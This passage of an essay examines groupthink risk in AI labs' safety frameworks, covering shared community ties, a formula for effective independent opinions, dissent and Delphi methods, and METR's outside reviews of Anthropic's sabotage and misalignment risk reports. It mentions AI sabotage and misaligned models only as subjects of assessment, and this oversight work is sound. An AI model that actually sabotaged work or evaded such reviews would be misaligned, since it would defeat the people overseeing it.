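The labs have learned from each other. In notes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger. METR helped shape the original idea. Karnofsky worked on it with METR before he joined Anthropic, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive.

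Research on the wider field is consistent with this. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes overlapping communities with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Their members share web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions, and have spread through companies, universities and policy organizations. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that these communities can be quite separate from the rest of AI research. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", a concept safety researchers regard as basic, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources.

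People disagree about how closed the AI safety community is. In an online exchange about METR in 2026, one critic recognized about half of its staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. Someone from METR replied that only two or three had previously worked full time on technical AI safety. Both could be right, since people can absorb a community's assumptions without ever working in it.

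However, the labs' policies differ on matters where a shared view should have made them agree. They treat manipulation and sabotage by AI systems differently, and OpenAI still promises the kind of halt that Anthropic no longer promises.

Copying is only one explanation for the places where the policies agree. Two labs that study the same experiments should reach similar conclusions if both reason well. Companies can also converge because a law requires it, as when OpenAI put manipulation back into its governance document because of the EU's Code. The Code cannot explain what the 2023 policies had in common, because it did not exist yet.

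The arbitrary details help distinguish between these explanations. Neither biology nor the law required OpenAI to divide its evidence into reports with almost the same names as Anthropic's, and OpenAI acknowledges the borrowing. But the two companies chose different baseline years for biological risk, although they could easily have copied this too. The labs seem to have borrowed procedures from each other more than conclusions. This is less worrying than copying conclusions, but they may still all have overlooked the same things.

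### How many opinions a group really has

A standard formula shows how much shared errors cost. Suppose each of *n* people makes errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the group's average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. With *m* fully independent people it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

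*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Sixteen colleagues whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide the equivalent of about 1.9 independent judgments (16 / 8.5). At that correlation, the unanimous final answer in Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff would carry about as much weight as two independent people agreeing. Nobody has measured the correlation at any lab, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

| Correlation between errors | 4 people | 16 people | 100 people |
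|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A group of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the group from 16 colleagues to 32 raises its worth from 1.88 to 1.94. Adding one equally skilled outsider with fully independent errors to the original 16 raises it to 2.88. To get that benefit, the lab would have to give the outsider about 35 per cent of the total weight, compared with less than 6 per cent in a simple vote of 17 people.

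The same calculation applies between companies. If three labs agree that a danger is remote and their errors correlate at 0.5, their agreement counts as much as one and a half independent opinions. A lab could estimate the correlation among its own staff by recording their separate forecasts of test results and checking how often they are wrong in the same direction.

### Rotation, criticism and reporting inside the labs

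OpenAI appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group for one year at a time and expects the chair to rotate. The stated aim is to keep perspectives fresh while preserving experience. But the company's leadership chooses every member and the chair, may reappoint them, and can make decisions without the group. A dominant leader is the condition for groupthink with the most evidence behind it, so rotation addresses a less important cause. Rotation would do more to prevent groupthink if the board chose some of the members.

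OpenAI's employees can also ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. This resembles one of Janis's nine remedies, in which members discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues and report the colleagues' reactions. Janis also recommended bringing outside experts to meetings. OpenAI's advisory group may seek independent expert opinions but doesn't have to.

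Anthropic has published some internal criticism. In 2025, it released a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team alongside its first report on sabotage risk. The misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report lists limitations and includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude may well catch gaps in an argument, but it can hardly count as an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and the assessment concerns whether such models are trustworthy.

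Janis also recommends appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the majority at every meeting. Experiments that Charles Schwenk pooled in 1990 suggest that this works better than relying on a single expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people who were assigned the role. Others may discount an assigned critic's arguments because they know the critic is playing a role, and the critic doesn't have to keep arguing after the meeting.

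A lab could apply this finding when it writes a Capabilities Report by finding the employee who most doubts the conclusion and giving that person time, data and a right of reply in the report. Whether any lab assigns anyone to dissent in its threshold decisions is unknown.

Reporting channels are more common. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, and the company promises to track and investigate it. Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting staff from retaliation, alongside version 3.4 of its main policy, which was current in early December 2026. Its 2024 policy let staff send such reports anonymously. These channels protect someone who sees a broken rule, but they are less suited to someone who thinks the company is correctly following a rule whose threshold is in the wrong place. Outsiders could judge the channels better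 if the labs published how many reports they receive and what they change as a result.

### Anonymous panels

In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question separately and anonymously. An organizer shows them a summary of everyone's answers, often with reasons, and they answer again. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict the boss in public or defend an earlier opinion.

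*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the evidence on Delphi groups. They were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. The studies are few and their methods vary, but the results favour Delphi, which costs very little.

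No published threshold decision appears to rest on a Delphi panel, whose members answer anonymously. Anthropic's staff surveys come closest, but Anthropic went back to people who had given awkward answers, so it must have known who they were. A Delphi panel would reduce the pressure on respondents, but their errors would still not be independent if they all came from the same community.

### Outside review and its first results

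External reviewers can help with both problems, since they bring different assumptions and don't depend on the chief executive for promotion. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing if the company decides that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Anthropic has gone further, and its arrangement has developed over a year of reviews by METR.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, asked for additional evidence, and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) judged the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. METR was much less convinced by the February Risk Report's argument about automated research.

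Two reviews of the August Risk Report followed, on quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Still, reviewers who know that the company can block publication may soften their criticism from the start, and a record of redactions would not show this.

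For the other review, METR saw a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

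Outside review ought to produce disagreements like this one, which shows that METR's ties to Anthropic did not prevent criticism. But the finding appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned, which is slow for a dispute about an early warning.

Anthropic is now trying to give reviewers a closer view. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team had started to receive the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and Anthropic also wants them to be financially and operationally independent of it. The change is partly a response to government, since the company had signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside evaluators. However, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used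 its power to request an external review of the August report.

Reviewers who work inside a company for months will understand it better, but they may also come to see its problems as its staff do. Janis also objected that outside groups increase the risk of leaks. A lab can limit both risks by using several reviewers and replacing them from time to time, but the reviewers need different backgrounds if their errors are to be less correlated. METR comes from the community that devised these policies. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which has first-hand experience of another lab's safeguards failing.
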